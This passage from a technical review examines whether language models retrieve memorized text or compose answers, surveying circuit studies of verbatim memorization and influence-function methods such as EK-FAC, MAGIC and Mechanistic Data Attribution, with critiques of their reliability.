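The classifiers had trouble recognizing the original groups. On a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the hardest group to recognize reached only 64.7%. The classifiers were particularly bad at recognizing recollection, which they often confused with the other groups. Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of dividing the texts and got the best score, 89.0%, with two kinds of memorized text. They call a memorized text guessed if it follows a simple pattern or if its continuation largely overlaps with the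 prompt, and recalled otherwise.

Fewer groups are easier to tell apart, but this explains only part of the improvement. The scores are about 53% and 84% when rescaled so that random guessing gives zero and perfect classification gives 100%. The new division doesn't use the number of copies. Repetition makes a text more likely to be memorized, but the model seems to attend to a text with 1,000 copies much as it does to one with a few dozen.

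Dentan and colleagues conclude that many extractable texts are guesses, and that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion. The first conclusion fits the retraining experiments. But high classification scores do not prove that the model produces guessed and recalled texts through different mechanisms, because a repeated phrase can leave a pattern in the attention map whether or not the model uses it to predict the next token.

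The second conclusion is less certain. Eichin and colleagues found that learning from other documents tended to undo the memorization of frequently repeated texts, so the model needed further copies to restore it. This happened much less with rare texts. The comparison used only 32 texts of each kind, but it suggests that the number of copies can affect how a text stays memorized even if it has no visible effect on the attention maps.

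### Does memorized text have its own circuit?

If reciting a passage required its own circuit, finding that circuit could help identify retrieval. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for one in GPT-Neo-125M, a small model also trained on the Pile, in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens. They then shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the passage, and so found where a single token determined whether it would recite the text.

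The researchers found the circuit that starts a recitation by comparing these borderline prompts with similar prompts from texts the model had not memorized. This circuit had 141 connections, or 0.43% of those in the model. They found the circuit that continues a recitation by comparing what happened after the memorized token with what happened after the token the model had rated more likely. That circuit had 14 connections.

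The researchers then replaced the activity in these connections with activity from the comparison prompts. Doing this to the starting circuit also stopped recitations that were already under way, reducing accuracy on the memorized token from 97% to about 13%. Doing it to the 14 connections that continue a recitation was much less effective at preventing one from starting. It did work on other kinds of text, however, reducing accuracy on web pages, for example, from 90.5% to 4.5%.

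This looks like a small, general circuit for recitation, but the circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced the activity with zeros or averages, so they may depend on the chosen comparison prompts. Making the model recite a text was also harder than stopping it, and the researchers suggest the circuits may stop recitation simply by promoting other words.

Another problem is that Lasy and colleagues chose passages because they were extractable, but did not test whether the model could have completed them without memorizing them. Their examples include short biographies of athletes, which often follow a standard form on Wikipedia. Some of the circuit may therefore complete a familiar kind of sentence.

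In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on invented facts and two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To force the model to memorize, they paired 5% of the training questions with wrong answers that no procedure could produce. The model eventually reproduced nearly all of these wrong answers while still answering new questions correctly.

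The circuit for new questions appeared to be a subset of the circuit for memorized ones, which suggests that the model still works through the intermediate step when it gives a stored answer. A simple classifier could recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity in over 30% of the memorized cases, compared with 5% by chance, even though the model went on to give the wrong answer. Removing the bridge entity, here the name of Adam's mentor, also made the model substantially less likely to give the memorized answer, though the effect was smaller than on new questions.

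A model trained to add four-digit numbers first learned to add correctly, even for sums that had wrong answers in its training data, and only later memorized the wrong answers. It memorized them by slightly changing how existing neurons responded. For 3536 + 4028, one neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the model give the memorized answer, 6108, instead of 7564. When the researchers restored the MLP activity from before the change, the model mostly lost the memorized answers but could still add.

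These results weaken the test of removing Texas to see whether the model still answers "Austin", because in Du and colleagues' model a stored answer still depended partly on the intermediate step. Larger models may behave differently, especially when the stored answer is correct and doesn't compete with what the model would have computed.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, argue for a clearer separation between recall and reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and looked for components that responded more to one kind than the other. Disabling the recall components reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by about 2%. Disabling the reasoning components reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%.

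With 30 questions of each kind, a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. The questions also differ in ways that have little to do with retrieval. A recall question might ask for the capital of France, while the matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The second question is longer and provides the facts, and a model could answer it by associating Paris directly with Europe. The other reasoning tasks were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which differ even more from simple factual questions.

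The results on location are inconsistent too. Fartale and colleagues report that early and middle layers mainly handle recall and deeper layers mainly handle reasoning. But of the model's 28 layers, those that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those that favoured recall included 17, 19 and 25. The summary also mentions Llama and Mistral models, although the experiments described used only Qwen.

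### Looking for the memory in the weights

Another approach looks for memorization in the model's weights instead of tracing a circuit for one prompt. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) divides the weights of each MLP by how sensitive the model's error is to changes in them. A change that affects how the model handles many inputs should affect its average error much more than a change that affects a single memorized passage.

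For each weight matrix, the method records the activity going in and the error signals, or gradients, at the output. It summarizes the first in a matrix $A$ and the second in a matrix $G$, and estimates the curvature of the error as

$$F \approx G \otimes A.$$

The patterns in $A$ and $G$ then give a way to split the weights into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. The aim is to separate the components used for verbatim memorization from those used for more general abilities.

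The curvature is an average over the whole dataset, so it does not show how the model answered a particular question. Researchers could remove the components associated with memorization and see whether the answer changes. But a rarely used fact, such as the state in which a small town lies, might also have little effect on the average error, so it could be removed too. An answer composed from that fact could then fail in the same way as a stored one.

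Eichin and colleagues tracked how training changed the weights. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, memorized texts became easier to predict than comparable texts within the first 1% of training. A model with 1 billion parameters could predict more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized texts by step 10,000, around the time its basic grammar stopped improving rapidly. The model therefore memorized text while it was still learning general patterns.

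The researchers then identified the weights that had contributed most to reinforcing the memorized texts during training. Setting a tiny fraction of them to zero stopped the model from reproducing those texts, with little effect on its predictions for other texts. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, changing a single attention head was enough. They tested this on the same texts they had used to select the weights, so it is unclear how well the selection would work for other passages.

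This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found no single place that contained a whole memorized passage. They inserted internal activity from the copy of Pythia that had memorized the passages into the copy that had not. The second copy could then produce the next memorized token or two, but hardly ever four. In most layers, more than half of the successful insertions still worked when the second copy processed the inserted activity with its own attention or MLP weights. The model therefore already had much of what it used to recite the passages before it was trained on them.

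Both results can be right, because a component can be necessary for a recitation without storing the text. For example, an attention head might pass on information about the prompt that later layers need to produce the passage. Disabling the head would stop the recitation but leave the rest of the stored information in the model.

Huang and colleagues found evidence of such leftover information when they tested methods for making GPT-Neo 125M forget memorized passages. After two of these methods, the model still produced 22% of the passages in full when given the original prompts. The share rose to 56% when they changed a few words of the prompt or started at a different point in the passage.

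### What a circuit can show about retrieval

The location of a circuit is poor evidence of retrieval, because the studies point to different parts of the model.

| Study | What the researchers located | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Components that differed most after a model memorized new passages | Mainly layers 1, 3 and 4 of a small model |
| Dentan and colleagues | Attention that distinguishes recalled text | The last layers |
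| Eichin and colleagues | Weights through which training most reinforced memorized texts | Mainly the lower layers |
| Fartale and colleagues | Layers that responded more to factual questions | Mostly layers 3 to 15 of 28 |

These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, since a model may store information in one place during training and use it in another to choose a word. But an active component in an early or late layer could fit either retrieval or composition.

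The shape of a circuit is more informative, though it can also mislead. A direct path from Dallas to Austin suggests retrieval, but the transcoder may have skipped a step that the model took. If the path goes through Texas, that suggests composition, but Du and colleagues' model used the intermediate step even for answers it had memorized.

Sensitivity to wording is not a reliable sign either. Models often complete the opening of *Harry Potter* with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Stanford AI Lab reports that the same words follow when the prompt replaces the Dursleys with "Mr and Mrs Slytherin" and changes their house number. Huang and colleagues think this happens because the model uses general features, such as a connection with Harry Potter, instead of the exact words. So a model that still answers "Austin" after someone rephrases the question could be using a memorized text.

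For the Dallas question, removing Texas is not enough to rule out retrieval, since a stored answer may depend on it too. Swapping in California at normal strength is a useful second test, because if the model had stored the answer for Dallas, we would have no reason to expect "Sacramento". If both interventions change the answer, retrieval is a much less plausible explanation.

If a model's checkpoints and training text are available, researchers can also trace the same prompt in a control model that never saw the matching document. If the control gives the same answer through the same circuit, the document wasn't needed for that answer. If only the model trained on the document gives the answer, researchers can compare the two circuits to see what the document changed. It may have added a new direct association, or supplied a missing fact that the model now uses in an existing two-step procedure.

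## Estimating which training documents influenced an answer

A control model can show whether one matching document was needed for an answer, but nobody can retrain a large model once for each of its millions of documents. Influence functions estimate each document's effect on an answer from the finished model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used them to argue that the way models reason about simple mathematics is "unlike retrieval". That argument depends on how accurate the estimates are and on what it means when a document has little influence.

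### How an influence function works

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts document $z$. In the idealized case, training finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over all $N$ documents:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

At this minimum, the documents' pushes on the weights cancel out, so the gradient $\nabla J(\theta^*)$ is zero. If we give one document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to a new point where the pushes cancel again:

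$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0,$$

where the Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. We can solve this for the movement of the weights. Let $f$ be the quantity we care about, such as the log-probability of "Austin". Multiplying the movement by the gradient of $f$ gives the document's influence:

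$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Moving the weights along $\nabla f$, the gradient of the answer, makes "Austin" more probable. Training on the document moves them along $-\nabla L$, the negative gradient of the document's loss. If the two directions are similar, the document tends to support the answer.

The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the weights. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same push moves the weights a hundredth as far in the sharper direction, because moving them that way raises the loss on the rest of the training data faster.

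Removing a document means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. We can check this on a model with a single weight $\theta$, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is their mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The model's answer is $\theta$ itself, so the gradient of the answer is 1. The influence of 10 is therefore 6, and the predicted change in the answer from removing it is $-6/4 = -1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is $-2$.

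The prediction is too small because the formula extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the 10's weight to its full removal. As the 10 loses weight, the other numbers make up more of the total weight, so each further reduction moves the mean by more. For a mean, the true change is $N/(N-1)$ times the estimate, a negligible difference with a million numbers. Removing $k$ numbers together makes the factor $N/(N-k)$, so the estimate is about 1% too small when a hundredth of the data is removed, and half the true value when half is removed.

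Developers usually stop training a neural network before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate a more local effect: how the finished model would change if a document counted somewhat more in the training loss while a penalty kept the model close to its current weights and outputs. They expect this estimate to miss major changes during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. As a result, the documents from which a model first learned to look up a state's capital might get low scores, even if the model depends on that ability.

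### What EK-FAC approximates

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion rows and columns, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes it manageable with two assumptions. The first is that layers are independent, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. The second is that a layer's incoming activity and error signals are independent, so that matrix can be approximated from two much smaller ones, one for each, as in the loss-curvature method in the previous section. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million. The eigenvalue correction then keeps the directions given by the two matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one.

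*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that this correction improves influence estimates. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it in their experiments and used the simpler version, K-FAC.

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as a far slower, older method. However, they measured accuracy against the local effect described above and did not test how well that effect matches real training.

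EK-FAC makes it feasible to approximate the Hessian, but the gradients still take a lot of computation. Each document's gradient has as many entries as the MLP layers have parameters, and researchers have to compare it with the gradient for every question. According to Ruis and colleagues, ranking the whole pretraining set for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. They had enough compute for only one pass over a sample of the documents, so they had to hold the gradients for all their questions in memory at once. Even with the gradients compressed, memory limited them to about 80 questions.

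### Factual answers and worked solutions

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They drew 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from throughout pretraining, about 2.5 billion tokens in all. They asked each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions.

The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as $(7 - 4) \times 7$ for the smaller model, linear equations such as $5x + 21 = 91$ for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The researchers chose problem types that the models solved at least 80% of the time. For each question, they ranked all 5 million documents by their influence on the probability of the full response, including the steps the model wrote out.

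They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for each question. They searched for keywords, used a larger model to find answers that the keywords missed, and checked the results by hand. For the 7B model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the 35B model, they found 30% and none. They gave the 35B model more obscure factual questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, which may explain why they found fewer of those answers.

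Documents that showed how to solve a problem ranked high more often. The researchers found formulas or code for calculating a slope among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. Code was also overrepresented near the top of the rankings for reasoning questions.

The researchers also compared the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. The scores tended to correlate when two questions required the same procedure with different numbers, most strongly for questions about slopes in the 35B model. The scores did not correlate for most pairs of factual questions.

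For example, one page of practice problems on the order of operations contained the step $5 - 3 = 2$. It ranked second for the question $(5 - 3) \times 12$, which needs that step, but it was among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Its influence on the other questions presumably came from the way it solved problems, not from that step.

Individual documents also influenced reasoning answers less than factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the response. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving solutions.

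### Does low influence rule out retrieval?

If a model retrieves an answer from one rare document, that document should have a lot of influence. If the answer appears in 1,000 documents, each should have very little, because removing one leaves 999 others. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many sequences, and concluded that typical behaviour does not come from memorizing a handful of them. That conclusion is reasonable, but the model may still have memorized something that thousands of documents repeat.

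Suppose that a model's support for an answer grows with the number of copies $n$ as $n/(n + 10)$, so each additional copy adds less. This formula is invented, but it shows how much the effect of one document can differ from the effect of the group.

| Copies in the training text | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
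| 10 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 copies, the model depends almost entirely on the group, yet adding up the single effects would suggest that the group hardly matters.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect by retraining models. Their dataset had 1,000 unique question-and-answer pairs and another 100 pairs that each came in five versions, four of them with one word of the answer replaced at random. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of the data.

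The models memorized pairs with near-duplicates more, even though each of those pairs had less influence. Training on a unique pair reduced the model's loss on that pair by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a pair with near-duplicates. But the models reproduced answers much more closely when the pair had near-duplicates, with an average similarity score of 0.36 compared with 0.07 for unique pairs.

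Meeus and colleagues also found that, for unique pairs, the most influential document had about nine times as much influence as the next one. With near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3. A researcher who finds many documents with similar scores should therefore check whether they contain the same information.

In Ruis and colleagues' own results for the 35B model, the most influential documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, which isn't the expected pattern either. The researchers suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, but warn that the difference could be noise.

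### Answers that were present but ranked low

A stronger argument for their conclusion is that the sample did contain answers to many of the reasoning steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found such answers in documents ranked outside the top 500. For example, one page with the sum $5 + 4 = 9$ ranked 2,140th for a question that needed it. They also counted how many documents with answers reached the top 0.02%.

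| Model | What the document contained | Documents found | In the top 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Answer to a factual question | 73 | 35 |
| 7B | Answer to a reasoning step | 43 | 9 |
| 35B | Answer to a factual question | 17 | 15 |
| 35B | Answer to a reasoning step | 7 | 4 |

Factual answers reached the top more often, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But only one document in 5,000 would rank there by chance, so the answers to reasoning steps also ranked very high. The search may have covered the top ranks more thoroughly than the rest, which would inflate all four shares. The counts for the 35B model are also very small.

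Duplication could also explain why many steps ranked low. Small sums like $5 + 4 = 9$ appear in many documents, while few mention when the Beinecke Library opened. Even if the model stored both answers the same way, we would expect a typical document to have less influence on the sum. A fairer comparison would match factual answers and sums by how often they appear in the training text.

The correlation between questions is harder to explain as retrieval of sums. A document that states $5 + 4 = 9$ should help only with questions that need this sum. But the scores cover the whole response, including phrases such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", and a model could also retrieve the standard wording of a solution.

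To rule out superficial similarity, Ruis and colleagues used control questions that gave the answer in the prompt, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These mostly showed no correlation. However, the responses to these questions don't contain the usual steps for calculating a slope, so the controls can't rule out shared wording in the solutions as a cause. The researchers acknowledge that the format of the steps explains some of the correlation, but they attribute most of it to the procedure.

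Words the model is almost certain to write contribute little to the gradient, which limits the problem. Measuring influence only on the number that completes each step would still be better. If the same documents supported the correct numbers across different problems, retrieval of standard wording could not explain the overlap.

### Removing a whole group

The most direct way to handle duplication is to remove every document that contains the suspected answer and retrain. For the step $5 - 3 = 2$, this would mean removing documents that state the equation in any form, including "five minus three is two". A second model would be trained without worked problems that use other numbers, and a third without the same amount of randomly chosen arithmetic text.

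| Text removed | If the model retrieves the sum | If it calculates the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement of $5 - 3 = 2$ | Fails on this sum but not on others | Little change |
| Worked problems with other numbers | Little change | May fail on many sums |
| Random arithmetic text | Little change | Little change |

If the model failed on $5 - 3$, that would show that it retrieves this step, but not that it retrieves the whole solution. It could still compose the solution by multiplying the stored result. To test for a stored solution, researchers would have to remove full solutions to the problem and keep the individual sums.

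Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran a similar experiment on a 152-million-parameter model. Half of its training text came from the web and half was artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiplied first and then added, but none that added first and then multiplied. The model eventually solved all 200 test problems in that untrained order.

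They then went back to a version that could solve only 17 of the problems and continued its training, leaving out one kind of text at a time. They repeated each run three times.

| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random text | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

The model needed the worked examples far more than the single sums. But the worked examples had the same format as the test questions, so the model may have needed them to learn how to present an answer. It had also trained on some single sums before the researchers removed the rest, so those may have mattered less.

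The experiment also shows why adding up individual scores can be misleading. Worked examples were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of text blocks as in the training data overall. Their average score was close to zero, even though without them the model learned nothing useful for the test.

Some researchers have tried to correct the estimates for groups without retraining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how documents interact. If $u_S$ is the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L$ over the documents in a group $S$, the estimated effect of removing the group is

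$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^T u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^T H_f\, u_S,$$

where $H_f$ is the curvature of the quantity $f$. The left-hand term adds up the individual effects. The right-hand term is large when the documents all push the model in similar directions, as duplicates do.

This matched the results of retraining much better than the plain sum did in six tests on small classifiers. It is less clear whether it would work for a sentence with 1,000 copies. Both terms describe the finished model, which already predicts the sentence well, and removing every copy could take the model far from that state.

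### What the study left out

Ruis and colleagues could not compute influence for the entire pretraining set, so the most important documents for a reasoning question may have been missing from their sample. They think this is unlikely to explain the results, since the documents that ranked high were clearly relevant and the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps. But a sample is weak evidence of how many copies of an answer the model saw in total.

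The estimates cover only the MLP layers and treat attention as fixed. A model probably uses attention to copy a number from one step to the next, so the study could miss documents that taught the model to do this.

Influence functions also require a quantity that changes smoothly, so the researchers measured how probable the response was rather than whether it was correct. As a partial check of this choice, they fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading questions. After they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and trained again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. Removing the examples chosen by a simpler method, which compares gradients without the Hessian, gave 43%, so EK-FAC's advantage was small. The test covered only fine-tuning because the same experiment on pretraining would have been extremely expensive.

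The responses came from instruction-tuned versions of the models, while the document gradients and the Hessian came from the base models. The study therefore left out the instruction data, which matters for mathematics because that data often contains worked solutions.

The study also doesn't address hidden composition of the kind the Dallas question requires, because the models wrote out their steps. A model that has written "7 − 4 = 3" can read the 3 from its own text, while Claude has to represent Texas internally.

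### Checking the estimates against retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers usually remove random parts of the training data, retrain, and compare the actual changes in the model's output with the predicted ones. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the two. A score of 1 means the method ranked the changes correctly, while guessing would score 0.

Checking the effect of a single document is much harder, because two training runs on the same data differ by chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation between the predicted and actual effects of single removals in a small network until the researchers averaged over a very large number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to check 50 examples.

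*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this randomness by fixing the model's starting weights and the order of the data. It works backwards through the recorded training run, without approximating the Hessian, to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have affected every later step and, through those steps, the answer.

MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97 when the researchers removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B. EK-FAC and TRAK, another popular method, did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, because it still treats removal as a small change.

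MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute per question as the training run, which makes it impractical for pretraining a large model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC with a method intended to recover the influence scores for many questions at once.

Long training runs are also a problem. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million parameters. The calculation overflowed, leaving 45% of the scores unusable. Limiting the size of the numbers fixed the overflow, but the scores then barely predicted the effects of retraining.

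| Method | Training it covered | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning Gemma-2B | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | 100-step stretches of training a 152M model | 0.86–0.99 |
| MAGIC, with limits on the calculation | A full training run of an 86M model | 0.17–0.22 |

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which analysed related methods but not MAGIC, also traced an important type of error mainly to the length of training and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

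Even accurate scores may apply only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the rankings of the same text blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09, though the kinds of text overrepresented at the extremes stayed much the same. The page from which a model learned that Dallas is in Texas may therefore differ between training runs, even if every resulting model answers "Austin".

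### Do the scores find the right facts?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small models they trained. For a fact such as the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences about only one of them if that name was fairly rare. They kept only the facts that a model learned from the full text but not from the filtered text. A good method should rank the removed sentences near the top for influence.

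For facts, at most 35% of the top ten results contained both names for models trained on a general collection, and at most 26% for those trained on Wikipedia. The methods did better on grammar, scoring up to 86% on one type of sentence. The factual test is a little too strict, because sentences with only one of the names may also have helped the model learn the fact.

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two names. Such sentences may make an answer more likely in general without linking it to the question. For the Dallas prompt, a list of influential documents might therefore consist mostly of pages about Austin, and that list would fit retrieval and composition equally well.

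The order of the names may matter too. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A page that mentions Austin before Dallas might therefore do little to make "Austin" more likely after "Dallas".

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on several tasks and found that none was best at all of them. For the test on facts, they changed names in the supporting text to make it harder to find by matching words. With Llama 3.1 8B, comparing gradients placed 62.6% of the supporting text in the top 50 results. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts did about as well (62.5%), while a keyword search found 31.3%.

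Jiao and colleagues did not run EK-FAC on the 8B model because it required too much computation. On a 1B model, it ranked less of the supporting text in the top 50 than comparing representations did (48.5% versus 55.2%), but it was better at ranking a relevant text first.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They also argue, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

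### Which estimates to trust

The most reliable estimates are MAGIC scores for fine-tuning or a short stretch of training, when only a small part of the data is removed. They can show which fine-tuning examples taught a model an invented fact, such as Nadia's favourite programming language, but not where a finished model learned about Dallas, because it probably learned this over a long pretraining run.

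Patterns across many documents are more trustworthy than any single document's rank. In most of Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests, sentences with the relevant construction scored higher on average than the rest, even when many individual results were wrong. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked this kind of result with 270 retrained models of 67 million parameters each. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential indirect examples of a grammatical rule reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences.

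The correlation that Ruis and colleagues found between similar problems is also a pattern of this kind, so it is better evidence than the rank of any particular page. It supports the idea that the models learned general procedures, but they may still have retrieved individual steps or standard wording.

An EK-FAC ranking of individual pretraining documents for a large model deserves the least confidence. None of these studies checked such a ranking by repeating pretraining for a model with billions of parameters, and tests on smaller models and on fine-tuning give mixed results. The ranking can still suggest what to investigate. A researcher could group the top documents by what they state, use text search to find more copies, and then retrain a small open model without the whole group.

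## Tracing a circuit back to its training data

The influence functions in the previous section estimate which documents made an answer more likely. Researchers can use the same formula to estimate which documents strengthened one part of the model, such as an attention head or a Texas feature. Chen and colleagues call their version Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA). In principle, MDA could identify which documents taught a model each step from Dallas to Austin, but its main test involved a much simpler circuit.

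### How Mechanistic Data Attribution works

MDA makes two changes to an ordinary influence function. It replaces the answer with a probe, which is a number measuring how well one component does its job. It also restricts the gradients to the weights of that component, $\theta_C$. The influence of a document $z$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_C} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta)^T\, \hat{H}_C^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_C} L(z, \theta),$$

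where $\hat{H}_C$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian for those weights alone. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training should improve the component.

Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. In the random sequence "lamp seven green lamp", an induction head at the second "lamp" should look back to the first one and promote "seven". Grammar and factual knowledge are no help here, so success depends on copying. The probe runs the model on $M$ sequences of this kind and adds up how much the head itself promotes the correct next token:

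$$f_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t^{(m)} \cdot W_U[y_t^{(m)}].$$

Here $r_t$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it should copy, and $W_U[y_t]$ is the direction that raises that token's score.

When the researchers used a probe that measured only whether the head attended to the right place, and not what it then promoted, the documents they selected with it had less effect on the head.

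### What retraining showed

The researchers trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch, because the public checkpoints were too far apart to show when induction heads appear. For each model, they ranked all the text, roughly a million samples, from the 800 to 1,200 training steps in which the chosen head formed. They then repeated these steps, either adding extra copies of the highest-ranked samples or ignoring those samples. The selected samples made up at most about a tenth of the text.

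Ignoring the samples chosen by MDA delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. The chosen samples also had a stronger effect than a stricter control set, which matched them in short repeated phrases, source and entropy, so the method found more than simple repetition.

Besides LaTeX and XML markup, the top samples included repetitive program code and one sample that only repeated the letters "Aczg". A language model extracted patterns from the top samples and wrote programs that generated similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% in all four models. For the largest model, text based on the smallest model's samples raised scores more than text based on its own samples (10% versus 3%). This suggests that the structure of the text matters more than the particular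 documents.

But the induction heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed the top samples or repeated them. They also continued to develop when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during part of the crucial period. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads come from the training text as a whole, and that the top samples mainly affect how quickly they form.

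A high MDA score is therefore not evidence that the model needed a document. If quiz pages sped up the formation of a circuit for finding state capitals, the model might still learn the same circuit later without them.

Chen and colleagues also ranked training text for induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples included a numbered list of television episodes and a table of months and values, which again contain obvious patterns. But they did not retrain these models, so they showed only that the rankings looked plausible. Ranking the text for the 7-billion-parameter model took 384 hours on A100 GPUs.

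### From attention heads to features

Making a claim about the Dallas example requires a method that works for features, not just attention heads. Chen and colleagues did a preliminary study of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia 70M. The text they found for a LaTeX feature contained mathematical notation, but they did not test whether removing that text would change the feature.

Their suggested recipe for features computes gradients only for the autoencoder's weights. This is a problem for tracing training data because those weights are not part of the language model, so its training never changed them. To find out which documents led the model to represent Texas, researchers need gradients for the language model's weights.

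Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, calculate this directly. They choose a direction $v$ that stands for a concept and measure how active it is at some layer $\ell$ when the model reads a prompt $x$. If $a_\ell(x, \theta)$ is the model's activity there, the influence of a document on the concept (with the same sign convention as above) is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big[v \cdot a_\ell(x, \theta)\big]^T H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

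The experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Removing the examples with the most influence on an "evil" direction and retraining made the models behave less harmfully. This worked better than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions on all four sets of examples. On three of the sets, the two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, so the examples that influence a concept can be quite different from those that influence an output.

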